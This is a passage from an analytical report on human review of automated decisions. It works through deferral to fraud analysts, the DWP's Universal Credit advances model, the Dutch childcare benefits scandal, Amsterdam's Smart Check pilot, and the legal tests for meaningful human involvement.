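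Madras and colleagues tested their method with simulated reviewers on two datasets, one of American defendants and one of patients. They trained one reviewer to be strongly biased and made another unreliable by reversing each of its decisions about younger defendants, or male patients, with a probability of 30 per cent. With the biased reviewer, the system learned to refer cases from the two groups at different rates, and it balanced accuracy and fairness better than the older method. With the unreliable reviewer, it referred fewer of the cases that the reviewer handled badly. The best combination of model and reviewer was more accurate than either alone, even though the reviewer was less accurate than the model.

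In the defendant data, the simulated reviewers had help that few real reviewers get, because they knew whether the person later committed a violent offence, which is part of what the model was meant to predict.

Leitão and colleagues list several obstacles to using the method in practice. It needs a reviewer's decision on every case in the training data, but fraud analysts see only the difficult ones. It doesn't account for workload, so it could send every alert to the best analyst. The model also stops learning from the kinds of case it is likely to pass on, so it handles them badly if the analysts are away.

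A company with several analysts could send group B's payments to one who is fairer. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, extend the method to reviewers with different skills and biases. They tested it on tweets that crowdworkers had rated for offensive language, and the versions with a fairness goal reduced the disparity between dialect groups.

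### Higher accuracy, wider gap

Sending uncertain cases to people can raise overall accuracy and still widen the accuracy gap between groups. Suppose a model correctly decides 90 per cent of 800 payments from group A and 80 per cent of 200 from group B. The fifth of each group's payments that the model is least certain about go to analysts, who decide 90 per cent of them correctly in each group.

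| Correct decisions | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 720 of 800 (90%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 88% | 10 points |
| Payments the model keeps | 624 of 640 (97.5%) | 132 of 160 (82.5%) | 94.5% | 15 points |
| Final decisions, including the analysts' | 768 of 800 (96%) | 168 of 200 (84%) | 93.6% | 12 points |

Review lowers the error rate in both groups, but group B's rate goes from twice group A's to four times. Analysts see 64 of the model's 80 mistakes in group A, because it made most of them with low confidence, but only 12 of its 40 mistakes in group B, because it made most of those with high confidence. Better analysts could not close the gap, because the other 28 mistakes in group B never reach them. A supervisor who compared referral rates would miss the disparity, because the rate is exactly 20 per cent in each group.

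*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in five datasets of photos, text and chest X-rays. As the models withheld more of their uncertain predictions, average accuracy rose in all five, but the worst-off group gained less than the others or lost accuracy. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half of the predictions raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst-off group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the next worst.

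Most of these groups were not demographic. One consisted of patients who had fluid around the lung but no chest tube. Models can miss the fluid in these patients if they have learned to rely on the tube as a sign of it. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be similarly accurate for every group, withholding uncertain predictions then improved accuracy for all of them, but this training method requires knowing the groups in the training data.

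More recent work finds the same problem with race and sex. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, trained a model to predict from American data whether people had a high income. Withholding the lowest-confidence predictions, about 20 per cent of the total, raised accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent. The share of high earners whom the model wrongly labelled as low earners fell for white men but rose for other groups, and the gap between white men and black women reached 40 percentage points.

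Lenders and colleagues then also withheld predictions that looked unfair. Their software first looks for groups that the model often marks down, such as black women in their thirties who work in management. It then compares each person in such a group with the ten most similar white men and the ten most similar other people. If the white men did much better and the model is confident in its prediction, the software sends the prediction to a reviewer, along with the comparison. The widest gap between groups in wrongly labelled high earners fell to 20 points, and accuracy was 80 per cent.

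Those figures cover only the predictions the model kept. Removing suspicious predictions improves the figures, but the people affected benefit only if reviewers decide their cases fairly, and no reviewers took part. Without human review, the software also reverses some predictions that look both unfair and uncertain.

*FairlyUncertain* (2024) likewise found that withholding uncertain predictions reduced errors without evening out results between groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that such rules affect small subgroups unequally and proposes withholding a prediction only when the data contradict both possible answers.

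A system can refer cases from different groups at similar rates. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), a system that predicted pupils' answers to maths questions withheld between 19 and 22 per cent of its predictions for each gender. The rate was higher for the oldest pupils (22 to 29 per cent) than for the youngest (15 to 18 per cent), probably because older pupils get harder questions. But as the payment example shows, a rule with equal referral rates may still catch a larger share of one group's mistakes than another's.

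### How the mix of alerts affects the analysts

Deferral rules can also change how well people judge the cases they receive. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not. Participants classified 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies correctly when these made up half of the images, but only 62 per cent when they made up 90 per cent. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their answers after a long run of the same one, though they call this explanation exploratory.

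If fraud analysts reacted the same way to a queue of mostly honest payments, they would wrongly block more of them. But experienced analysts probably know that most alerts are false, while Pesenti and colleagues told participants nothing about the mix of cases. The researchers suggest warning reviewers that cases may be unevenly distributed, which would cost a company almost nothing.

### Fifty simulated analysts

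To compare deferral rules, researchers need to know what each analyst would have decided on each case, but few companies can afford to have a whole team review the same files. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) therefore provides a dataset of one million applications to open a bank account, with 50 simulated fraud analysts. The applications are also artificial, generated from a bank's anonymised records.

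The simulation starts from the correct answer and sometimes reverses it. For an honest application with details **x**, the chance that an analyst wrongly rejects it is

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta_0 - \alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + w_M M(\mathbf{x})}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{w} + w_M^2}}\right)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. β₀ sets the analyst's basic error rate, **w** sets how much each detail of the application matters, and *w*<sub>M</sub> sets the influence of the model's score *M*. α controls how much errors vary from case to case. A similar formula gives the chance of missing a fraud.

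Alves and colleagues used these settings to create four types of analyst: standard analysts, those who rely on fewer details, those who mostly follow the model, and unfair ones who are more likely to reject honest older customers. They also limited how many cases each analyst could take from a batch of 250 or 5,000 applications. In some tests, half the analysts were absent.

The table shows results when no analysts are absent and all have equal workloads. The model automatically rejects the riskiest 5 per cent of applications, analysts decide the next riskiest, and the system accepts the rest. The fairness ratio compares two age groups' rates of wrongful rejection, with the lower rate divided by the higher.

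| Who decides | Cost of errors | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 918 | 0.33 |
| Model and standard analysts | 731–742 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Model and analysts who mostly follow it | 813–816 | 0.37–0.39 |
| Model and unfair analysts | 712–736 | 0.19–0.23 |
| Model and unfair analysts, with cases matched to analysts | 682–714 | 0.23–0.26 |

A bank that looked only at cost would choose the unfair analysts, even though the system would then wrongly reject one age group four to five times as often as the other. This disparity barely affects the cost measure, because one missed fraud counts as much as about 19 wrongly rejected honest customers. Assigning cases based on each analyst's predicted errors helped a little, but the ratio between the two groups' wrongful rejection rates was still worse than with the model alone.

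Feedzai (2025), a fraud-prevention company whose researchers helped build the dataset, has since released a new version along with OpenL2D, the software that generates the analysts. Alves, Leitão and colleagues describe OpenL2D as a way to test learning to defer with adjustable decision-making and limits on workload.

Simulated analysts are useful for finding faults in a deferral rule because researchers know every correct answer and exactly how biased each analyst is. They can therefore check whether the rule detects the bias and avoids it. A rule that fails with an analyst whose bias follows a fixed formula is unlikely to work with a real analyst.

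But a rule that works with simulated analysts may not work at a bank, because the researchers chose how those analysts err. Alves and colleagues warn that their formula may exaggerate bias, and that a real system would need data from real experts. The simulated analysts' chance of error on a file does not depend on earlier files, so they cannot react to a lopsided mix of files as Pesenti and colleagues' participants did. The simulation also does not explain why a real reviewer might follow advice more readily for one group than for another.

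### Sampling the payments that nobody flagged

A company that investigates only its alerts gets a distorted picture of who commits fraud. Suppose it handles 80,000 payments from group A and 20,000 from group B, and 1 per cent of the payments in each group are fraudulent. Its alert rule flags 3,200 payments from group A and 1,800 from group B, and analysts find 320 and 140 frauds among them. The recorded fraud rate is 0.4 per cent for group A and 0.7 per cent for group B, so group B looks almost twice as prone to fraud.

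The rule has missed 480 frauds in group A and 60 in group B. Cardholders will report some of these, but people who rarely check their statements will report fewer, so the disparity an organisation observes can differ from the true one. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this difference.

Sending analysts a random sample of unflagged payments would show what the rule misses. If the company samples 50 of the 9,500 unflagged payments each day, each sampled payment represents 190. If the first 500 sampled contain no fraud, the fraud rate among unflagged payments is probably below 0.6 per cent. Comparing groups would take much longer. By Singh and colleagues' formula, the company would need about 17,000 sampled payments, half from each group, to detect the difference in this example. Collecting them at 50 a day would take most of a year.

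The sample also shows how analysts judge ordinary payments, which the company needs to know before it can train a system to defer to them. It may reveal new kinds of fraud too, since Leitão and colleagues note that fraudsters change their methods in response to detection. As with planted test files, analysts should not be able to tell which payments came from the sample. Mixing these payments with the alerts, as the British benefits department does with claims, helps to conceal their source.

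Payments that the software blocks automatically need a separate sample because, as with refused loans, their true outcome stays unknown. The company could send some to an analyst before the block takes effect. This would give a few honest customers a second look, but the analyst might make the same mistake as the model. Letting a random few through would show more clearly whether the blocks were right, but it would also let through some fraud. The company could limit its losses by doing this only with small payments, but it would then learn nothing about the large ones.

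## Fraud review in the British and Dutch benefit systems

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) mixes low-risk requests with those its fraud model flags, and doesn't tell staff which are which. It also publishes how often the model refers people from different groups, which few organisations do. Dutch tax officials who checked childcare benefits knew that a file had a high risk score but not why, and their work became part of a scandal that led the Dutch government to resign.

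### How the advances model works

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, usually wait about five weeks for their first payment. Those who cannot manage until then can ask for an advance of up to the amount of that payment and repay it later. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) once made every claimant attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance, according to its December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, from the National Audit Office (NAO), dates the use of a machine-learning model to May 2022.

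A request now goes through these steps:

1. The model uses details of the claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent.
2. If the estimate is low and no other fraud control intervenes, the DWP's software approves the advance, usually on the same day.
3. If the estimate is high, the request goes to an employee, who examines the available evidence and approves or refuses it.

The fairness assessment in the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) calls the employee's decision the "ultimate safeguard" and says the model makes no automated decisions. No refusal is automated, but nobody approves the referrals, and nobody looks at most of the requests that the software pays.

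The DWP employees who review cases see no risk score and do not know that the model made the referral, so they cannot defer to it as the Greek teachers deferred to an AI's marks. The DWP also sends them a random sample of low-risk requests, partly to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence of what you already suspect. Reviewers who know that some files are ordinary have a reason to consider that an applicant forgot to include a bank statement, which they might otherwise read as concealment.

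How well this works depends on how many low-risk requests are in the queue, and the DWP's description is confusing. It combines random samples of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", and reports that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as this combined sample does. If the sample were half high-risk and half low-risk, that figure would be impossible. With *h* and *l* as the shares of fraud that staff find in the two halves, the ratio would be

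$$\frac{h}{\tfrac{1}{2}(h+l)} = \frac{2h}{h+l} \le 2.$$

The DWP probably means that it takes the same fraction of each kind of request or reweights the results. Either way, the share of low-risk requests in a reviewer's queue is unknown. If it is one in a hundred, reviewers can safely assume that nearly every request they see is suspicious.

Hiding which requests the model picked also prevents reviewers from warning its developers that it keeps picking older people. The DWP has to find that out from the totals.

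### Whom the model refers

The assessment covers the year to March 2025, when the DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. It gives two disparity ratios for each group, one for how often the model refers the group's requests (the referral ratio) and one for the share of those referrals that staff refuse (the upheld ratio). The DWP compares each group with the largest one and, following the four-fifths rule, calls a ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

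Neither ratio measures how often each group has a valid request held up. If staff refuse a share *u* of the comparison group's referrals, and *R* and *U* are the referral and upheld ratios, the ratio of valid requests held up is

$$R \cdot \frac{1 - uU}{1 - u}.$$

The DWP does not publish *u*, but its estimate of fraud and error on advances suggests a rough upper limit. That estimate is between nothing and £60 million, or at most 7.5 per cent of the money. If a similar share of requests is fraudulent or wrong, and the model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as a random sample, staff refuse at most about 22 per cent of its referrals. So most people the model refers probably have valid requests. The last column of the table assumes that staff refuse 20 per cent of the comparison group's referrals.

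| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Upheld ratio | Valid requests held up (estimated ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.1 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.1 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 59 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
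| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

The DWP rightly advises caution about the figure of 49.24, because people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. They can get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or by moving from an older benefit.

That ratio also puts an upper limit on the share of people the model refers, a figure the DWP withholds. Even if the model referred everyone aged 66 and over, it would have referred only 1 in 49 people aged 35 to 44, or about 2 per cent. For ages 55 to 65, the limit is 2.80 times as high, or 5.7 per cent. So the model refers only a small minority of people under 66, although referral rates differ greatly between age groups.

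### Equal uphold rates and honest claimants

The model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and staff upheld the referrals at almost the same rate for both groups. The similar rates could mean that the model treats the groups alike, since a referral would be about as likely to be right for one as for the other.

Suppose 10,000 people in each group ask for an advance, and the model refers 100 UK nationals and 227 non-UK nationals. Staff refuse 20 of the UK nationals (20 per cent) and 44 of the others (19.4 per cent), which gives the published upheld ratio of 0.97. The remaining 80 UK nationals and 183 others had valid requests, so non-UK nationals with valid requests had to wait 2.3 times as often. As long as the upheld ratio is below 1, this figure cannot fall below 2.27, whatever refusal rate is assumed.

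This is the familiar conflict between fairness measures when base rates differ. The DWP points out that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a false request may share features with honest ones from a particular group. That may well explain part of the gap, but honest claimants still have to wait because their requests resemble false ones.

The median delay for a referred request that staff approved was one day, while requests that no fraud control picked out were paid the same day. Even a one-day delay might matter to someone who asks for an advance because their electricity meter has run out. The DWP gives no figure for the slowest cases and does not compare delays between groups.

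### The "consistency" standard

The DWP does not expect the referral ratio to be 1. It regards a result as good when the referral and upheld ratios are consistent, which in practice means both are above 1 or both are below it. It reasons that the model is then referring people from each group at a rate that fits the amount of fraud in that group's requests.

Couples pass this test with ratios of 0.83 and 0.24, which are both below 1 but far apart. With the same invented numbers, the model would refer 100 of 10,000 single claimants, and staff would refuse 20 of them. It would refer 83 of 10,000 couples, and staff would refuse 4. Staff would therefore review five referrals for each bad request they found from a single claimant, and about 21 for each one from a couple. Couples with valid requests would be held up about as often as single people, 79 times against 80, even though the referral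 ratio makes couples look better off.

The standard can also fail a model that does exactly what the DWP wants. Suppose one group has twice as much fraud as another, the model refers twice as many requests from the first group, and staff uphold a fifth of the referrals from each. Referrals are proportional to fraud, but the model fails the standard because the referral ratio is 2 and the upheld ratio is 1. The result for non-UK nationals is very similar, and the DWP counts it as an inconsistency.

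The upheld ratio measures how accurate the referrals are, and the underlying mistake is to treat it as a measure of how common fraud is in a group. If the DWP wants referrals to be equally accurate for every group, it should look for upheld ratios near 1. Referrals of non-UK nationals meet that standard, while referrals of couples and people over 55 clearly do not. If the DWP wants honest people in every group to be delayed equally often, referrals of non-UK nationals fail too. Either standard would be easier to defend than agreement in direction.

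The DWP concluded that for people over 45 the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect", and promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It also judged that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept the model running in the meantime.

An earlier NAO report had already noted some evidence that the model was biased towards selecting older people, and the DWP was analysing the model's fairness every week because of it, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. The weekly analysis had evidently not removed the problem by 2025, when the referral ratio for people aged 55 to 65 was still 2.80.

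### When a refusal counts as the truth

The DWP counts a referral as correct if an employee then refuses to pay. Because the refusal is the outcome label, any bias in the employee's decision enters the figures used to detect bias.

The following table splits the same invented referrals in two ways. In the first, staff make no mistakes. In the second, they catch every fraud but also refuse some honest people. They refuse honest non-UK nationals more often than honest UK nationals, perhaps because they find foreign documents harder to verify.

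| | Referred | Fraudulent | Honest people refused | Total refused | Upheld ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate staff: UK nationals | 100 | 20 | 0 of 80 | 20 | |
| Accurate staff: non-UK nationals | 227 | 44 | 0 of 183 | 44 | 0.97 |
| Biased staff: UK nationals | 100 | 15 | 5 of 85 | 20 | |
| Biased staff: non-UK nationals | 227 | 17 | 27 of 210 | 44 | 0.97 |

With the biased staff, honest non-UK nationals who are referred are more than twice as likely to be refused as honest UK nationals who are referred. The model's referrals are also half as accurate for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. The DWP would publish an upheld ratio of 0.97 in either case.

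Nothing suggests that its staff really behave like this. The trouble is that the published figures would look the same if they did.

According to the transparency record, the model learns from "historic Advances outcome data", so retraining may reproduce past errors by staff. If staff have wrongly refused one group's requests more often, the next version could refer more of that group's requests for review. Staff would refuse some of them, and the records would appear to confirm the model's judgement.

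The random sample of low-risk requests partly solves this, because the DWP also learns about people it did not already suspect. But the same staff judge the sample, so a prejudice that affects their other decisions will affect these too.

The DWP lacks an independent measure of fraud, which would solve the rest of the problem. In a letter to MPs, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, the department's most senior civil servant, Peter Schofield (2025), acknowledged that it has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent. The department infers the level from its wider fraud statistics.

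A cheaper check would be to give a sample of refused requests to a second employee who doesn't know the first decision. If second reviewers would have paid 10 per cent of the refused UK nationals and 30 per cent of the others, the refusals would need investigating. Two reviewers with the same prejudice would still agree, so the DWP could also compare how often each group wins an appeal or gets an advance on a second request, which anyone refused can make.

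### Missing equality data

The DWP treats only the age comparison in the assessment as covering a protected characteristic. It can work out everyone's age from their date of birth, but it relies on optional questions for ethnicity, religion and other protected characteristics. It compares groups only when at least 70 per cent of people have answered, and too few of the people the model referred had done so.

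The caution is statistically justified. Suppose the model refers 1,000 people, and 600 of them state their ethnicity, of whom 150 belong to a minority. The minority's share of the referrals could be anything from 15 per cent, if nobody who declined to answer belongs to it, to 55 per cent, if everybody does. If the minority made up 20 per cent of all applicants, the DWP could not tell whether the model was referring too few minority applicants or far too many.

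As a result, nobody has published figures by sex, race or disability for a system that scores requests for over a million payments a year. The DWP could fill some of this gap by phoning a random sample of a few hundred referred claimants, after it has settled their requests, and asking them the questions again.

In place of the missing data, the DWP compared claimants by nationality, reported illness and whether they claimed as a couple. It warns that none of these can be used as a proxy for a protected characteristic, and says the Equality Act 2010 mentions nationality but does not protect it. That is hard to reconcile with the Act, which includes nationality in its definition of race. The disparity of 2.27 looks more serious if it concerns a protected characteristic, but because the DWP grouped all non-UK nationals together, the figure does not show which nationalities the model refers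 most.

With only one characteristic to work with, the DWP could not look at combinations, such as age and sex, either.

### Savings and outside scrutiny

The Public Accounts Committee (2025), which examines government spending for the House of Commons, questioned the DWP in December 2025. Schofield wrote in a letter afterwards that the model had directly saved under £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. Staff therefore refused roughly 2,300 requests a year, each saving a little over £700. If staff refuse at most 22 per cent of referrals, the model delays at least 8,000 valid requests a year.

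Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on what would happen without the model. Schofield argues that the DWP's controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud than the model caught directly. This is plausible, because fraudsters may stop trying, but the evidence is thin. The DWP estimated advances fraud at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22, before the model was in use, and at nothing to £60 million in 2024–25. The ranges overlap so much that fraud may not have fallen. The DWP's older figures are higher, at £98 million to £147 million for the 97,780 suspected cases it had identified by the end of 2019, but the definition of advances fraud has since changed, and the DWP introduced several other controls in the same period.

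This matters for fairness because the DWP defends the disparities as proportionate to the aim of preventing fraud. A critic quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* noted that this defence depends on the size of the problem and how well the tool works. In July 2025, Amnesty International and the privacy group Big Brother Watch warned that AI in the benefits system could worsen existing discrimination and accused the DWP of building a "wall of secrecy" around it, Computer Weekly reported. The publication of the fairness assessment later that month partly answers the complaint about secrecy, but the transparency record leaves most of the technical questions unanswered under an exemption in freedom-of-information law.

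The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, looked into complaints that the model discriminated by nationality. It was satisfied and decided to take no further action, as it reported in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (August 2026). The DWP had shown it classified information, including during a visit, and assured it that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model".

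That assurance is narrower than the complaints, because a model can refer non-UK nationals more than twice as often without any data on nationality, just as a lender can disadvantage women by penalising career gaps. The IMA also concluded that the European citizens it protects are at no increased risk of disadvantage. This could be true if the disparity falls mainly on people from other countries, but the published figures don't separate the two groups. Publishing the referral ratio for European citizens would let others check the conclusion without exposing how the model works.

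Parliament has kept asking about the model. The DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which the Public Accounts Committee published in September, concerns an assessment of the model's effectiveness. In October an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of these referrals the department had upheld, and the rates for each protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that the DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates. The answer seems to depend on distinguishing a request for an advance from a claim, or a review before payment from an investigation, which might not matter to a claimant waiting for money.

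The distinction may soon matter to more people. In November 2026 the DWP was testing a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Staff will again make all the decisions, and researchers again warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage. A review of a whole claim can put more money at stake than a request for an advance and may take the claimant more time. The DWP would therefore be wise to decide how it will collect equality data, and what it will count as a correct referral, before the model leaves testing.

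### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and reclaims the money if it later decides that they did not qualify. From 2013, it used a model trained on past applications to give new ones a risk score. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report on the scandal, one factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official manually reviewed the highest-scoring applications but was given no information about why their scores were high.

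The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. Nationality was an explicit risk factor in the model, so anyone able to check the model's inputs could have found it without searching for a proxy. The officials who reviewed the files could not check those inputs.

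An unexplained warning is probably worse than no warning, because an official who sees no warning can at least start with an open mind. The high scores gave the Dutch officials grounds for suspicion, but the officials could not check whether the scores made sense without knowing the reasons for them.

The authority's wider culture reinforced this suspicion. Officials who investigated organised fraud reportedly assumed that 80 per cent of the parents under investigation were guilty. In 2019 an advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner called the authority's handling of such cases institutionally biased.

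A starting assumption like that can make a trivial fault look like proof. Suppose a missing signature is twice as common in fraudulent files as in honest ones. An examiner who starts out 80 per cent sure of fraud (odds of 4 to 1) should be 89 per cent sure (8 to 1) after finding one. An examiner who starts at 5 per cent should still be below 10 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the first will stop the payments and the second will probably ask the parent to sign. The British practice of mixing in low-risk requests is a sensible attempt to keep the starting assumption low.

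The rules made the damage worse. For years the authority reclaimed a whole year's benefit from parents who had made small mistakes, such as failing to prove they had paid their own contribution in full. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. Families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and many fell deep into debt.

Under such rules, careful review of each file can still produce a discriminatory result. Suppose 10,000 parents with Dutch citizenship and 10,000 without it receive the benefit, and 10 per cent of each group have a small fault in their paperwork. If the authority checks 5 per cent of the citizens and 20 per cent of the others, and officials find every fault in the files they check, 50 citizens and 200 others lose the whole benefit, a cruel penalty for a small fault. A second official who reread all 250 files would find a real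 fault in each one, because the bias is in the choice of files to check.

Many parents lost their benefits because investigators suspected their childcare agency and stopped payments to its customers as a group. A fairer model would not have changed those investigations. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

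Some people noticed the injustice early. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented many of the parents, suspected that their foreign backgrounds had affected their treatment. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, warned in a memo that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman also criticised the authority's conduct that year. All three were looking at many families together, but none could stop the recoveries. Journalists and members of parliament had to keep up the pressure for several more years before the authorities corrected the policy.

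### Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model

Amsterdam wanted to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the project in detail and published their findings in June 2025.

The city's developers trained the model on records of earlier investigations. It used 15 details about each applicant and left out gender, nationality and age. Before putting it to use, they tested it for bias and found that it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. They then gave some of the training records more weight, which reduced the gap.

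In 2023 the city tried the revised model on real applications. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also selected cases no better than caseworkers did, so the city abandoned it.

Neither stage of testing would have been enough alone. Tests on old records caught the first bias before it reached any applicant, but they made the revised model look fairer than it was. One likely reason is that the old investigations covered people whom staff already had some reason to suspect, so they were a poor guide to applicants as a whole. The pilot's small number of cases may also have exaggerated the new gaps.

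A council that represents welfare recipients in Amsterdam had objected to the city scoring people for suspicion at all. Whether to do so is a decision for the human in command, and comparing error rates cannot settle it. After the city abandoned the model, caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, and they can also be biased.

### Who noticed, and who could correct it

In all three cases, the evidence of bias came from people who compared many cases or examined how the model worked.

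| Problem | Who found it | When |
|---|---|---|
| British model refers older people and non-UK nationals more often | Analysts who compared group totals | While the model was in use |
| Dutch model uses nationality as a risk factor | Data protection regulator | Years after the model's introduction |
| Dutch authority treats parents unjustly | Lawyer, internal adviser, ombudsman and journalists | After many families had lost their benefits |
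| First version of Amsterdam's model wrongly flags migrants | Developers, using old records | Before any live use |
| Revised version wrongly flags Dutch nationals and women | City staff who ran the pilot | Before full release |

The British case reviewers still helped individuals by paying those whose evidence was sound. This also reduced the disparity between people aged 55 to 65 and people aged 35 to 44, although the reviewers did not know that the model had a role in their queue. Multiplying the two published ratios for the older group gives the ratio of its refusals per request scored to those of the younger group, which is 2.80 × 0.58, or 1.62. If software had refused every request that the model flagged, the ratio would have been 2.80.

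Staff review barely changed the ratio for non-UK nationals, which was 2.27 after the model's referrals and 2.20 after the staff's decisions. Either fraud is that much more common among requests in the names of non-UK nationals, or the staff make the same mistake as the model. To find out which, the DWP would need an assessment of those requests that does not rely on the same staff.

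## When human involvement counts as meaningful in law

A DWP employee can pay an advance even though the model flagged the request. But a lender's clerk who has ten seconds to confirm each refusal, or whose manager routinely reverses her overrides, is present for the decision but cannot change the result. Lawmakers have tried to distinguish these cases, mostly by requiring "meaningful" or "effective" human involvement.

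### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has four things:

- *Causal power*: she can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does an override that colleagues ignore by default.
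- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the risk and about what would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk.

Here is how the conditions might apply to a case reviewer who checks 40 refusals a day for a lender, and to a supervisor who sees the lender's weekly figures for each group.

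| Condition | Case reviewer | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can approve a refused applicant, but cannot move the threshold | Can move the threshold or pause refusals |
| Epistemic access | Sees the file, but not how often the software refuses each group | Sees each group's refusal rate, but not whether a given refusal was fair |
| Self-control | May lose concentration after dozens of similar files | May lose concentration after months of normal figures |
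| Fitting intentions | May avoid overrides if each one requires a written report | May avoid a pause if her bonus depends on the volume of loans |

The answer depends on the risk. The reviewer could meet all four conditions for the risk that this applicant is unfairly refused, but lack the power and knowledge to deal with a gap between groups. Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. On that view, a lender cannot make the reviewer morally responsible for the gap by putting her name on the files, although the law may assign liability differently.

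They also warn that roles can conflict. A personnel manager who must both invite the best candidates and prevent unfairness may have to choose between the two when the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper.

Under the definition, "sufficient" knowledge means enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight, so a job description is not enough to tell whether a reviewer has it. Someone has to test whether she catches unfair decisions, for instance by planting some among the files she reviews.

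### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a loan or a job usually has such effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

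Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, adding a nominal human reviewer does not exempt a decision from Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The review must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber.

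The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, SCHUFA withheld the details and said its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation from either company, since the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

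A lender's sign-off may therefore come too late to count as meaningful human involvement. The court did not say what percentage of decisions must follow the score before a lender is drawing "strongly" on it. If staff approve 2 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score looks like the decision, but that is much harder to argue if they approve 30.

But an independent reviewer can still be unfair. If she reverses refusals twice as often for one group as for another, she is plainly making her own decisions, so she could pass the legal test while making the disparity worse.

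### Britain's rules since February 2026

On 5 February 2026 Britain finished replacing its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Organisations may now let software make most significant decisions alone if they offer safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, remain more restricted.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict something about a person. Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to specify what does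 or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

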